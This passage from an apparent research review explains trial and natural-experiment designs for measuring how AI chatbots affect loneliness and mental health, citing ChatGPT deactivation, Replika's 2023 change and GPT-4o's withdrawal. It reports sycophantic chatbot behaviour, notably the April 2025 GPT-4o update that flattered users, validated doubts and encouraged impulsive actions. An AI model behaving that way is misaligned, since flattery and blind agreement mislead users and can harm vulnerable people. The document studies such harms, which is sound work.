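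Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did time with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT had caused either change. They suggest holidays or the season as other possible explanations.

The trial's main result changed between versions of the paper. The March 2025 version reported that, after adjusting for time spent with ChatGPT, people using voice ended up less lonely and less dependent than people using text. But being assigned voice led people to talk for longer, and adjusting for an effect of the assignment can undo the balance that randomisation creates. The later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of either the voice or the type of conversation.

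The trial reports that people who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. The amount of use was not randomised, however, and lonely people may have talked for longer. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the whole trial, so the absence of an effect is weak evidence about slow harms.

A trial that varies the chatbot's behaviour has the advantage that participants need not know which kind of chatbot they have. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial of this kind with 1,364 American adults. One group discussed personal dilemmas with a chatbot that affirmed their views. Other groups had a neutral chatbot, a challenging one or none. Participants in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations each.

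Three of the four main outcomes, including how well people felt other humans understood them, did not differ significantly between the affirming and neutral chatbots. On the fourth, people with the affirming chatbot scored 0.37 points closer to preferring AI over friends and family for advice, on a seven-point scale. They spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group did, but were less satisfied with their social lives, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, or 0.20 standard deviations lower. However, satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and the researchers had picked topics on which blind agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship.

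The researchers ran every conversation on the November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, during the research, but this did not affect the API snapshot. However, the snapshot kept no memory between conversations, so participants had a plainer product than most people use. Kirk and colleagues' steering-vector trial used a fixed open-weight model for a similar purpose.

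### Two weeks without AI

None of these trials could show what AI does to people who have relied on it for years. According to *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026), this gap was one reason Dora Zhao, a doctoral student at Stanford University, led a deactivation experiment. The other reason was that most people use AI for everyday tasks, while most research on loneliness had looked at its use for companionship.

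Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans on Prolific who had used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of conversation topics. The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device.

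The experiment, including the follow-up, ran from 6 May to 7 July 2026. GPT-5.5 Instant had become ChatGPT's default model on 5 May, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol just after the experiment ended. The default model therefore stayed the same throughout the experiment, although participants had formed their habits with earlier models.

The table shows how the 14-day group differed from the one-day group, in standard deviations. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the longer break had no effect.

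| Outcome | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Loneliness two weeks later | −0.16 | 0.02 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.02 |
| In-person contact | +0.18 | 0.02 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | 0.05 |

The results for support and in-person contact remained significant after the researchers adjusted for testing several outcomes, but the result for satisfaction did not. In daily surveys, the 14-day group also reported seeing more people. They did not spend significantly more time socialising on average (p = 0.08), though the gap between the groups widened over the two weeks. They worked about as long as the one-day group. The break had no significant effect on emotional state or general well-being.

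A fall in loneliness of 0.10 standard deviations is small for one person. If everyone's score fell by that much and scores followed a bell curve, the share of people more than two standard deviations above the original average would drop from 2.28% to 1.79%.

The estimate is also uncertain. Its p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.19 to −0.01. Zhao and colleagues recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.30, and measuring each person five times made the estimate just precise enough to distinguish 0.10 from zero. A significant result in such a study tends to be an overestimate, because if the true effect were 0.05, for example, an estimate would have to be nearly twice that size to reach significance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a p-value threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, and neither loneliness result meets it.

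### How far to trust the result

As in the social media experiments, participants knew they were taking a break, so expectation may explain some of the benefit. Giving the comparison group a one-day break made the study's purpose harder to guess, but participants still knew whether their break lasted a day or a fortnight. It is somewhat reassuring that participants did not report better moods, since they probably would have if the benefit came only from expectation.

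The sample left out people who would not give up AI for $40 a week. They may include the people who depend on it most, for whom a break could be more helpful or more distressing. Only 74% of the one-day group completed the final survey of the two weeks, compared with 86% of the 14-day group, even though the one-day group had less to do. This is probably because the 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus for keeping to the break, while the one-day group could earn $5.71.

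Dropout alone is unlikely to explain the effect of 0.10, but it could explain part of it. As a rough calculation, if the missing members of the 14-day group changed as much as those who stayed, loneliness in the missing 26% of the one-day group would have to have fallen by about 0.39 standard deviations more than in the rest of that group to cancel the effect. That is a large difference for people who gave up AI for a day. At the follow-up, 442 of the original 625 people answered, including only 66% of the one-day group.

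In the 14-day group, 81% of those who completed the final survey kept fully to the break. If the other 19% gained nothing, the effect on those who complied would be about 0.12 instead of 0.10. The extension could not detect use of Claude or Gemini on a phone, so the researchers relied on participants to report it.

Two weeks after the break ended, the 14-day group reported using AI much less than the one-day group reported. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time spent. The records vary a great deal from person to person and cover only ChatGPT, so a real reduction might not show up in them. Participants may also have wrongly believed they had cut down. If taking part changed how they reported their AI use, it may also have changed how they reported their loneliness.

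An OpenAI research grant paid part of the participants' compensation. Zhao and colleagues say that they decided to study ChatGPT before receiving the money, and that the company had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish. The funding is less of a concern here because the result was unflattering to OpenAI.

### What a break can reveal about years of use

A trial in which people stop using AI for two weeks can detect only the harm that is reversible in that time. Suppose two years of using ChatGPT have raised a woman's loneliness by 0.30 standard deviations, 0.10 because she asks ChatGPT questions she used to ask colleagues and 0.20 because friendships have lapsed. During the break she may start asking her colleagues again, but she is unlikely to rebuild the friendships. A trial of people like her would find a benefit of 0.10 and miss the other 0.20.

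Trials of abstaining can also overstate the harm of AI use. Someone who has relied on ChatGPT for recipes and spreadsheets may need more help in the first fortnight without it than someone who never used it. In the deactivation experiment, 7.7% of the 14-day group's written answers mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some of that contact may result from stopping suddenly and might fade as people relearn how to manage alone.

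The benefit of the two-week break was larger for people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer (p = 0.02). We would expect this if harm builds up as AI becomes part of people's routines and a short break can undo it. If long use mainly did lasting damage, the break would not necessarily help long-standing users more than others. People were also not randomly assigned to join earlier or later, and early users may differ from later ones in their jobs or personalities.

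The benefit was no larger for people who used AI for more time each day (p = 0.97). This seems to be evidence against a harm that depends on the amount of use, but participants estimated their own daily times, and errors in those estimates could hide a real link. The sample also included no light users.

Loneliness had not returned two weeks after people went back to AI, though it should have if everyday use caused it directly. People may have kept up contacts they made during the break, or the result may partly reflect expectation and dropout. A better trial would randomly assign people to breaks of two, eight or 26 weeks and keep measuring them for several months after they resumed. If the benefit grew with the length of the break, some of the harm would be slow to reverse.

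### Keeping a trial running when the model changes

A two-week trial can finish before the next release, but a two-year trial will span several versions, so its designers need a plan for replacing them. In a platform trial, researchers can add and drop treatments while keeping one set of rules and one comparison group. RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for Covid-19, dropped hydroxychloroquine in 2020 after finding no benefit and went on adding other drugs.

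A platform trial of companion chatbots could begin with one group that uses no companion and two groups that use different products. When a company withdraws one of the products, its group would stop recruiting and a group for the successor would open. People already in the closed group would stay in the study, and researchers could randomly assign half of them to the successor and half to no companion. This would show how switching to the successor, compared with stopping, affects people with a history of use.

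Testing several AI versions against one comparison group saves money because it takes fewer participants. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,570 people per group, so three separate trials, each with its own comparison group, would need about 9,420 people. A platform trial, in which the three versions share a comparison group, would need about 6,280. But if that group happened to be unusually lonely, all three versions would look better than they are.

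Researchers must also compare each version's users with people who joined the comparison group during the same months. People who joined in 2027 may differ from those who joined in 2029 because of the season, the news or the amount of AI in everyday software. Reusing the 2027 group to judge a 2029 model would bring back the differences between periods that randomisation is meant to remove.

### The arithmetic of a bridging arm

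Sometimes a new version arrives after researchers have stopped recruiting people to go without AI. They can still compare it with no AI if they have a bridging arm, a group kept on an old version whose effect they already know. Suppose an earlier trial found that the old model raised loneliness by 0.20 standard deviations compared with no AI, and a later one finds that the new model's effect is 0.05 lower than the old one's. Then:

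New against none = (old against none) + (new against old) = 0.20 + (−0.05) = 0.15

Suppose each comparison has a standard error of 0.06, which takes about 560 people per group. The standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be from the truth by chance. When the two comparisons are independent, their squared standard errors add:

Standard error = √(0.06² + 0.06²) = 0.085

The 95% interval for the new model's effect is 0.15 ± 1.96 × 0.085, or −0.02 to 0.32. The old model's interval was 0.08 to 0.32, which excludes zero. The researchers can therefore be fairly sure that the old model did harm, but they can't be sure about the new one, even though their best estimate for it is only slightly lower. A larger second comparison would reduce the standard error of the new model's estimate, but not below 0.06, the standard error of the first comparison.

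If researchers compare each new model only with the one before it, the total error grows with each comparison. In the table, the estimate stays at 0.15 and each comparison has a standard error of 0.06.

| Links between the newest model and no AI | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct comparison) | 0.060 | 0.03 to 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.085 | −0.02 to 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.104 | −0.05 to 0.35 |
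| 4 | 0.120 | −0.09 to 0.39 |

A better plan is to compare every new model with the same frozen one. The chain then never has more than two links, so the standard error stays at 0.085 however many versions appear. This is a good reason to choose a frozen model that will remain available, such as an open-weight one.

The sum also assumes that the frozen model would still have the effect it had in the first trial, which may not be true. People who have grown used to GPT-6 may find a model from 2024 slow and ignorant, talk to it less and become less attached to it. The frozen model would then do less harm than before, and adding the old figure of 0.20 would make the new model look worse than it is. Researchers could check this by running a small group without AI alongside the bridging arm every year or two.

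### Small repeated randomisations

Harrison and colleagues propose repeating small trials as a product changes, instead of running a single large trial. Their evaluation of the Medly tutor brought together 39 trials run by teachers, and an online platform handled the randomisation and much of the analysis. Once such a system exists, schools can test the next version at little extra cost. This approach suits an outcome that appears in four weeks, such as a test score. For a slow harm, each small trial would still have to last as long as the harm takes to appear.

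Harrison and colleagues call these "micro-randomised" trials, but the term more often means a trial that randomises the same person repeatedly. For example, a chatbot could be randomly set to be warm or neutral each evening. With 500 people and 60 evenings, researchers would have 30,000 randomised evenings to compare. They could learn within two months whether a warm chatbot leads people to talk for longer or to see fewer friends the next day.

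A trial that randomly switches each participant's AI between warm and neutral from one evening to the next cannot measure the harm of two years of warmth, because every participant gets a mixture of both. Warmth one evening may also affect behaviour the next, which makes the two conditions harder to compare. Such a trial is most useful for finding which features of a new version change an early marker of harm, so that researchers know which features to test for longer.

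### Encouraging use instead of assigning it

Few people will follow instructions about chatbots for two years. In an encouragement design, researchers randomly offer some people a reason to use a product, such as a free subscription, and leave the decision to them. They then compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who did not:

Effect on people whose use changed = difference in outcome ÷ difference in use

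Suppose a randomised offer raises the share of people using a companion app from 20% to 50%, and average loneliness is 0.03 standard deviations higher in the group that received the offer. The effect on people who used the app because of the offer is 0.03 divided by the 0.30 increase in use, or 0.10 standard deviations. This calculation assumes that the offer affects loneliness only through use of the app, and that it doesn't put anyone off using it. A free subscription probably meets the first assumption. An offer of evening classes to draw people away from chatbots would not, because the classes themselves provide company.

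The design works well when the model is updated, since the offer can stay the same. The trial then measures the effect of using the product through whatever updates arrive. The drawback is that it needs a large sample, because halving the difference in use between groups quadruples the number of people needed. To detect an effect of 0.10 when only 30% of people change their behaviour, a trial needs about 1,570 ÷ 0.30², or 17,400 people per group.

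### Holdout groups inside companies

An AI company could easily run a trial of that size. Software companies often keep a random share of users, called a holdout group, on the old version of a product or without a new feature. In a product with 700 million weekly users, a holdout of one in a thousand would contain 700,000 people. If OpenAI left a new memory feature switched off for such a group for a year, and surveyed random samples of both groups every few months, it could measure quite small effects of the feature on loneliness. The rest of the product could keep changing, as long as it changed the same way for both groups.

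Holding back a new feature from some users is more practical than holding back a whole model, because the latter would mean paying to keep an obsolete model running. Some users would get around the holdout by opening a second account or switching to another company's chatbot, which would make the effect look smaller. The greater difficulty is that only the company can run the trial, so outside researchers should ask it to register each long holdout in advance and commit to publishing the results.

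### The ethics of long trials

Researchers can justify assigning people to a treatment for years only while they are uncertain whether it is harmful, and that uncertainty may not last. A trial of companion chatbots therefore needs an independent committee that sees the results as they arrive and can stop any group. The committee needs stopping rules set in advance, because a slow harm will look like chance variation at first.

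Some trial designs do not expose anyone to a risk they had not already chosen. Researchers can randomly assign people who already use a product to use it less or to receive a protective feature, such as a reminder to take a break. They can also recruit people who have decided to start using an AI companion and ask a random half to wait six months, although a six-month wait cannot reveal a harm that takes two years to develop.

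Taking AI away carries risks too. Someone who relies on a chatbot to cope with panic attacks may be worse off without it, and a large payment could tempt them to give it up anyway. Excluding everyone with a mental health condition would be safer, but researchers would then learn nothing about the people of most concern. Chandra and colleagues deliberately recruited lonely people, and more than half of those they assigned to emotional conversations reported a mental health condition. At the end, participants rated whether AI had made their mental health worse, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The emotional conversation group averaged 1.57 and the comparison group 1.22. That difference is a mild warning, but a two-year trial would need to check such answers every few weeks and offer help.

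People in a bridging arm, who stay on a frozen model, miss later safety improvements. In Keeman and Keeman's tests, GPT-4o was worse than newer models at recognising a crisis. A trial that used it would need a separate, up-to-date system to detect signs of suicide risk and direct people to help. Researchers would then be studying the old model with a new safeguard, which differs from what people originally used.

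Companies usually run holdouts without asking users for specific consent. Facebook was widely criticised in 2014 when users learned that it had altered the emotional content of nearly 700,000 people's feeds as an experiment. Asking each user about every small test would be impractical, but a company that holds back a feature for a year to study loneliness could ask for volunteers and randomise only those who agree. The volunteers would be less typical of all users, but the sample would still be large.

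Ending a trial can itself hurt participants. One participant in the Microsoft study wrote of ChatGPT, "I cried saying goodbye to them on Monday night." Researchers should tell participants at the start when they will lose access, let them reduce their use gradually or keep the product where possible, and contact them again some weeks after the trial ends.

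## Learning from model updates and withdrawals

A model update disrupts a cohort study by changing what participants use partway through. But it also changes many people's exposure on a known date, for reasons unrelated to any one user's health, so researchers can treat it as a natural experiment. If they only compared users before and after the update, they would attribute to it the effects of everything else that changed in the same months. Two methods partly address this problem.

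### Projecting the old trend

An interrupted time series uses repeated measurements from before a change to project what would have happened without it. Suppose a companion app withdraws a model on 1 July. Its users' average loneliness, on a scale from 0 to 100, had been rising by half a point a month, from 40.0 in January to 42.5 in June. In July it jumps to 46.0 and stays there until September. The usual model is:

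Loneliness = a + b × month + c × after + d × months since the change + error

Here b is the old monthly trend, c is the immediate jump, d is the change in the trend, and "after" is 0 through June and 1 from July. The old trend would have given 43.0 in July, 43.5 in August and 44.0 in September. Actual loneliness was 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0 points higher, so c is 3 and d is −0.5. Loneliness jumped and then began to return to its old path. Comparing the averages before and after the start of July would have given a difference of 4.75 points, because that difference includes the rise already under way.

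*Large Language Lovers* (2026) applied this model to r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum about AI partners. It treated GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 as the change, and tracked the daily sentiment of posts and the share of posts about each topic.

The method suits effects that appear quickly. A slow harm would show up only as a slight bend in the trend some months later, and by then the company may have changed the model again. GPT-5.1, for example, came out 97 days after GPT-5.

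### Adding a comparison group

If a model were withdrawn in July and bad news that month made everyone lonelier, researchers using an interrupted time series would attribute the increase to the withdrawal. Difference-in-differences, the method used to study Facebook's arrival at colleges, addresses this by subtracting the change in loneliness among people who kept their model.

| Group | June | July | Change |
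|---|---|---|---|
| Lost the model | 42.5 | 46.0 | +3.5 |
| Kept their model | 41.5 | 43.0 | +1.5 |
| Difference between the changes | | | +2.0 |

The withdrawal now accounts for 2 points instead of 3. As in the college study, this estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the withdrawal. Researchers can check whether the groups followed similar trends in earlier months, although this does not prove that the trends would have stayed similar.

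Chatbot updates can break each of the method's conditions.

| Condition | How an update can break it |
|---|---|
| A sharp date | A company releases an update over several days, or changes it again soon afterwards |
| A comparison group on a similar trend | Companion users were already getting lonelier faster than people who use AI for work |
| No anticipation | Users hear about a withdrawal in advance and become upset before it happens |
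| No other change at the same time | A new model arrives together with new memory, voice or safety settings |

Suppose users in the example had learned of the withdrawal in early June, and their loneliness that month had already reached 44.0. The estimated effect would fall from 2.0 points to 0.5, even though the withdrawal had caused just as much distress. Researchers can avoid this by using measurements from before the announcement as the baseline. They should also keep users in the groups they belonged to at that point, since people who lose a model may move to the comparison group's product.

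A study can even get the date of a model change wrong. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) links each review of Character.AI to the app version active when the user posted it. But a company can change the model on its servers without releasing a new app version, so one version may cover several models.

### Staggered releases

When a change reaches groups at different times, an outside event is less likely to explain the results, because it would have to coincide with each date. The petition website Change.org introduced an AI writing tool region by region. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) analysed 279,131 petitions, using Australia for comparison because its earlier trends resembled those in the United States, Britain and Canada. The tool changed the petitions' language but did not improve their outcomes. The main analysis covered the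 65 weeks before the tool arrived and the 11 weeks after. Eleven weeks is long enough to detect a change in writing but not most slow harms.

OpenAI also withdrew GPT-4o in stages. Most ChatGPT users lost it on 13 February 2026, but according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, Business, Enterprise and Edu customers kept it until 3 April within custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks. The two groups could be compared over those seven weeks, but office workers are a poor match for people who confided in GPT-4o at home. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains that these organisations can turn on some older models for a limited time. Comparing workplaces that do with workplaces that don't might be better, because an organisation's decision is unlikely to depend on how lonely any one employee is.

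Staggered releases can mislead researchers who study harms that grow with continued use. Suppose a version makes people one point lonelier for every month they use it. Group A gets it in January and group B in July. By the end of August, both groups have become two points lonelier since the end of June, so researchers who use A as the comparison group will find no effect. They should compare B only with people who have not yet received the version.

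### Replika's change in February 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic role play for users everywhere. Companions that had returned users' advances now replied "let's change the subject". Moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March the company let people who had joined before February go back to the old version.

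*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. After the update, negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive posts from 24 to 60. Posts containing phrases from a mental health dictionary, such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%).

The researchers then made two difference-in-differences comparisons. The daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after the February 2023 change. It fell by 1 point around the same date in 2022, a difference of 12 points, and by 4 points after another Replika update in June 2023, a difference of 15. A seasonal pattern or a routine dislike of updates is therefore an unlikely explanation for the rise. But both comparisons use only Replika's forums, so they cannot rule out another event in February 2023 as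 the cause.

The people posting also changed. Forum posts rose from 93 a day to 374, and distressed users may have been more likely to post. If so, the share of distressed posts would rise faster than distress among users. The 3,784 people who posted in those two months were about 0.15% of the 2.5 million active users that De Freitas and colleagues report for Replika. Comparing people who had posted both before and after the change would have partly addressed this problem.

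Still, many posts explicitly blamed the update. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that software had classed as sad, and judged that 60 linked the sadness to changes in the user's Replika and 40 to losing it altogether. The update very probably upset many of these people, though De Freitas and colleagues accept that the forum data alone cannot establish causation. The data also end after less than four weeks, so they cannot show how long the distress lasted.

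### Four days of a sycophantic GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a suspected cause of harm. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI reduced the problem with a new system prompt late on 27 April, then began restoring the earlier version on 28 April, which took about 24 hours.

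When a company withdraws an update, researchers can identify its effects more easily because few other causes would appear and disappear on the same dates. Users are also unlikely to have changed their behaviour in anticipation, since OpenAI did not announce the update in advance. If crisis calls from ChatGPT users had risen on 25 April and fallen on 29 April, the update would be a likely cause. But four or five days is too short to reveal a harm that needs months of exposure, or to show whether people who had become more confident in a false belief gave it up afterwards.

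The update also combined several changes, including fresher data, users' thumbs-up ratings and new ways of using memory. OpenAI thinks each may have contributed to the sycophancy, so even if researchers found a clear effect on users, they would not know which change to avoid.

Before the release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different people. Their ratings, preferences and patterns of use suggested that they liked it. The company later decided that these measures had missed the problem. If it had also surveyed both groups about their mood and beliefs, the test would have been a short randomised trial of sycophancy.

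### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and restored it for paying users within days. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently retire GPT-4o 15 days later. Only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day at the time of the announcement (OpenAI, 2026). Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and three studies analysed posts about the changes.

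| Study | Posts | Period | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai | 1,482 in English | 6–14 August 2025 | 27% expressed attachment; 13% described relying on GPT-4o for tasks |
| Naito | 150 in Japanese and English | 8–9 August 2025 | 78% of Japanese posts and 38% of English ones expressed attachment |
| Wu | 61,846 | August 2025 to March 2026 | Users valued the relationship, but also objected to how OpenAI managed the change |

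*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) found that complaints about losing the choice of model went together with demands for users' rights. The distress may therefore have included anger at having no say as well as sadness about losing GPT-4o. The posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of almost four posts each, and Lai warns that people may exaggerate their feelings for a public audience.

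In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) attributes the difference between Japanese and English posts to culture, but the people who chose to post in each language may have differed in other ways. Naito stopped after 48 hours because OpenAI was changing GPT-5 without documenting it, so a longer study would have mixed reactions to several versions. The difficulty is real, but such a short study cannot show how long grief lasts.

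All three studies show that some people were strongly attached to GPT-4o, but they cannot show how common this was, because people who were indifferent or relieved had less reason to post. Lai and Wu searched only for #keep4o, which mainly finds people who wanted to keep the model. All three studies also have almost no posts from before the first removal, so they cannot measure whether anyone's mental health changed. Wu's collection is much larger, but it has both problems.

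### Three years of posts on r/ChatGPT

A general forum provides a longer record. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, analysed 137,154 posts by 89,346 people from December 2022 to November 2025. Software grouped the posts into topics, and GPT-4.1-mini labelled them. The researchers then described each topic's share of posts with a line that could bend only on the dates of 12 major model releases:

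Share on day t = starting level + Σ (change in slope at release j × days since release j)

The analysis lets each release affect the fitted trend only after its release date. To check that a change in slope did not depend on a few posts, the researchers repeated the analysis on 100 random resamples and kept changes that appeared in at least half. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and posts about feeling attached to it both began to rise more steeply at GPT-4o's release on 13 May 2024. Of the 2,253 posts on therapy and 2,926 on attachment, only 364 were about both, so these seem to be largely separate uses.

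The timing is suggestive, but the method allowed the trend to change only on release dates. A rise that began a few weeks before or after GPT-4o's release could therefore appear to start with it. OpenAI also introduced memory in April 2024 and an advanced voice mode in July. Dai and colleagues make no formal causal claim. A next step would be to run the same analysis with false release dates and on forums for other chatbots.

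What people post about on a forum also differs from what they usually do, because they post about what seems new or upsetting. Posts about therapy could become more common even if the number of people using ChatGPT for therapy stayed the same. In the week after GPT-5's release, at least 30.5% of complaints about it involved emotional engagement, although messages about companionship or social and emotional issues made up only about 2% of ChatGPT use. Dai and colleagues see the gap as evidence of how much such use matters to people. It may also arise because upset people are more willing to post.

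### Reddit users who took up Replika

Withdrawals show what happens when people lose an AI companion, while *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when they start using one. The team identified Reddit users who wrote phrases such as "my Replika" and compared their posts in the year before and after they first posted in a Replika forum.

The comparison groups were people who posted about other chatbots, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted about neither. The researchers used each person's earlier activity, vocabulary and signs of distress to estimate how likely they were to be a Replika user, then compared people with similar probabilities. This left 1,984 Replika users and between 5,657 and 6,770 people in each comparison group.

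The share of posts that software classified as expressing loneliness rose by 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points more among Replika users than in the comparison groups, and the share classified as expressing suicidal thoughts rose by 0.61 to 1.39 points more. Replika users also wrote more about other people, which the researchers consider a good sign.

The main weakness is that the starting date is a person's first post in a Replika forum, which may come months after they begin using the app and may have been prompted by something. The team searched for users from January 2023, a month before Replika removed erotic role play and forum activity quadrupled. Some people may therefore have first posted because their companion had changed. If so, the estimate mixes the effect of having Replika with the effect of losing part of it. The researchers could test this by leaving out everyone who first posted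 in February or March 2023.

The comparison also covered each person's entire Reddit history. Someone who joins a forum about companionship will probably write about loneliness more often, even if they feel no lonelier. Checking their posts elsewhere on Reddit would help. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that life events could also explain the results. A bereavement, for instance, could lead someone both to download Replika and to write about despair.

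### What distress after a withdrawal measures

Distress after a withdrawal is evidence of attachment and of a painful loss, but it does not show whether earlier use had made people better or worse off. People can grieve for something that was good for them. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users how much they would mourn various losses, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 64 for their Replika and 75 for a pet, but the higher score for pets does not suggest that pets had harmed their owners.

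Following people for longer gives some idea. The table shows invented figures for how loneliness changes after people lose their AI companion, compared with similar people who kept theirs. We assume that the shock fades within a year and that nobody switches to another chatbot.

| What the companion had been doing | After one month | After one year |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing loneliness | +3 | +1 |
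| Nothing | +3 | 0 |
| Increasing loneliness, reversibly | +3 | −1 |
| Increasing loneliness, permanently | +3 | 0 |

One month after a companion is withdrawn, its users look the same whether it had helped them, harmed them reversibly, harmed them permanently, or had no effect. After a year, users it had helped look different from those it had harmed reversibly, but permanent harm still looks like no effect. Only measurements from before people began using the companion could tell those two apart.

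When a model is withdrawn, most people switch to another. ChatGPT users who lost GPT-4o in August 2025 received GPT-5 immediately, so researchers can use the change to compare the two versions, but not to compare using ChatGPT with using no AI.

### Replacement as a harm

Frequent replacement may itself hurt people, even if every version is harmless while it lasts. De Freitas and colleagues tested reactions to updates in randomised experiments. In one, 320 users of AI companions imagined an update. Mourning averaged 8 out of 100 if the companion stayed the same and 51 if it turned cold. Being able to return to the old version lowered mourning to 39 among people whose companion had turned cold, but raised it to 16 among those whose companion had not changed, perhaps because the offer made them suspect a hidden difference.

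Users can feel a loss even when an update improves their companion. In another experiment, with 302 users, the average mourning score was 14 when nothing changed, 21 when the companion became better at understanding language, and 40 when its new abilities let it love hundreds of other users at the same time. The users only imagined these updates, and people often misjudge how they will feel, so the differences between groups are more informative than the scores.

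The harm from repeated replacements could add up. The free ChatGPT user who had seven default models by October 2026 went through six replacements in 14 months. If each caused two weeks of distress, the total would be 12 weeks. People might get used to replacements, or they might find each one harder than the last. Frequent changes could also protect some users by keeping them from becoming deeply attached to any one model.

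To find out, researchers would need people who experienced different numbers of replacements over the same period. They could compare users of products with different release schedules, though these users may differ in other ways. Comparing the two removals of GPT-4o would be a weak test of whether advance notice helps, even though OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice only for the second. The people still using GPT-4o in February 2026 had deliberately kept it and had already lost it once, so they were probably more attached than the average user at the first removal in August.

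### Using the next update as a test

A cohort study that is already running can avoid many of these weaknesses. It includes people who never post, and it has measured their loneliness before the update. If it also has their chat histories, researchers can estimate how much each person relied on the old version. If the update made people lonelier, someone who sent the old version 90% of their messages should be affected more than someone who sent it 10%. If loneliness rises equally in both, the cause is probably something other than the update.

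Once the team has written its analysis plan, it can run the same analysis on dates when nothing changed. If it finds "effects" on many of those dates, it should not trust the one it finds for the update. It can also test an outcome that the update should not affect, such as hay fever symptoms.

Studies can observe more people when a company replaces its default model, which affects nearly everyone in a cohort, than when it retires an older model that people have to select. If only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a typical day in early 2026, an ordinary cohort of 4,000 ChatGPT users would have included about four GPT-4o users. Researchers would have had to recruit more during the 15 days' notice, when the announcement might already have upset people.

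Researchers can also use a withdrawal to run a randomised trial. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it left the model available to programmers through its API. Researchers could have used the API to build a simple chat app, recruited people who were about to lose the model, and offered a random half continued access for six months. Comparing the two groups would have shown the effect of losing GPT-4o without having to assume that they would otherwise have followed similar trends. The app would not have had ChatGPT's memory or its exact version of the model, so some participants might have felt that they had lost their companion anyway. The trial would also have needed the same safeguards as a bridging arm.

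## Detecting rare and severe harms after release

Trials of chatbots have mostly followed hundreds or a few thousand people for a few weeks, so they would almost certainly miss a harm that strikes one user in 10,000 a year. If each person has a probability p of suffering the harm in a year, a study covering n person-years (people multiplied by years) has this chance of including a case:

Chance of at least one case = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

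For a 95% chance of including at least one case when p is 0.0001, n must be about 30,000. Dividing 3 by p is a quick way to get the same answer. Kirk and colleagues' trial of relationship-seeking AI had 2,028 participants for four weeks, or about 156 person-years, which gave it roughly a 1.5% chance of including such a case. Even then, a single case would be little evidence that AI caused it, because people who never use chatbots also become psychotic.

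Users of a popular product accumulate 30,000 person-years of use very quickly. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If they all used it throughout the year, they would reach that total about every 18 minutes, and a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 users a year would affect 90,000 of them. The hard part is noticing these cases and separating them from illness that would have happened without the chatbot.

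Medicines raise the same problem. In pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harm after they go on sale, investigators define a case, collect reports, look for a signal, examine individual cases and test the suspicion in health records. A regulator then decides whether to act.

### Agreeing on what counts as a case

"AI psychosis" has no settled definition. *Digital Adverse Events* proposes a much broader category, covering any unintended negative effect on a person's thinking, emotions, behaviour, relationships or mental health that is "temporally associated" with using a digital system. This wording does not imply a cause, which suits a scheme for collecting reports. But nearly everyone uses digital systems, so almost any mental illness would qualify unless the definition also included a minimum amount of use and a time limit.

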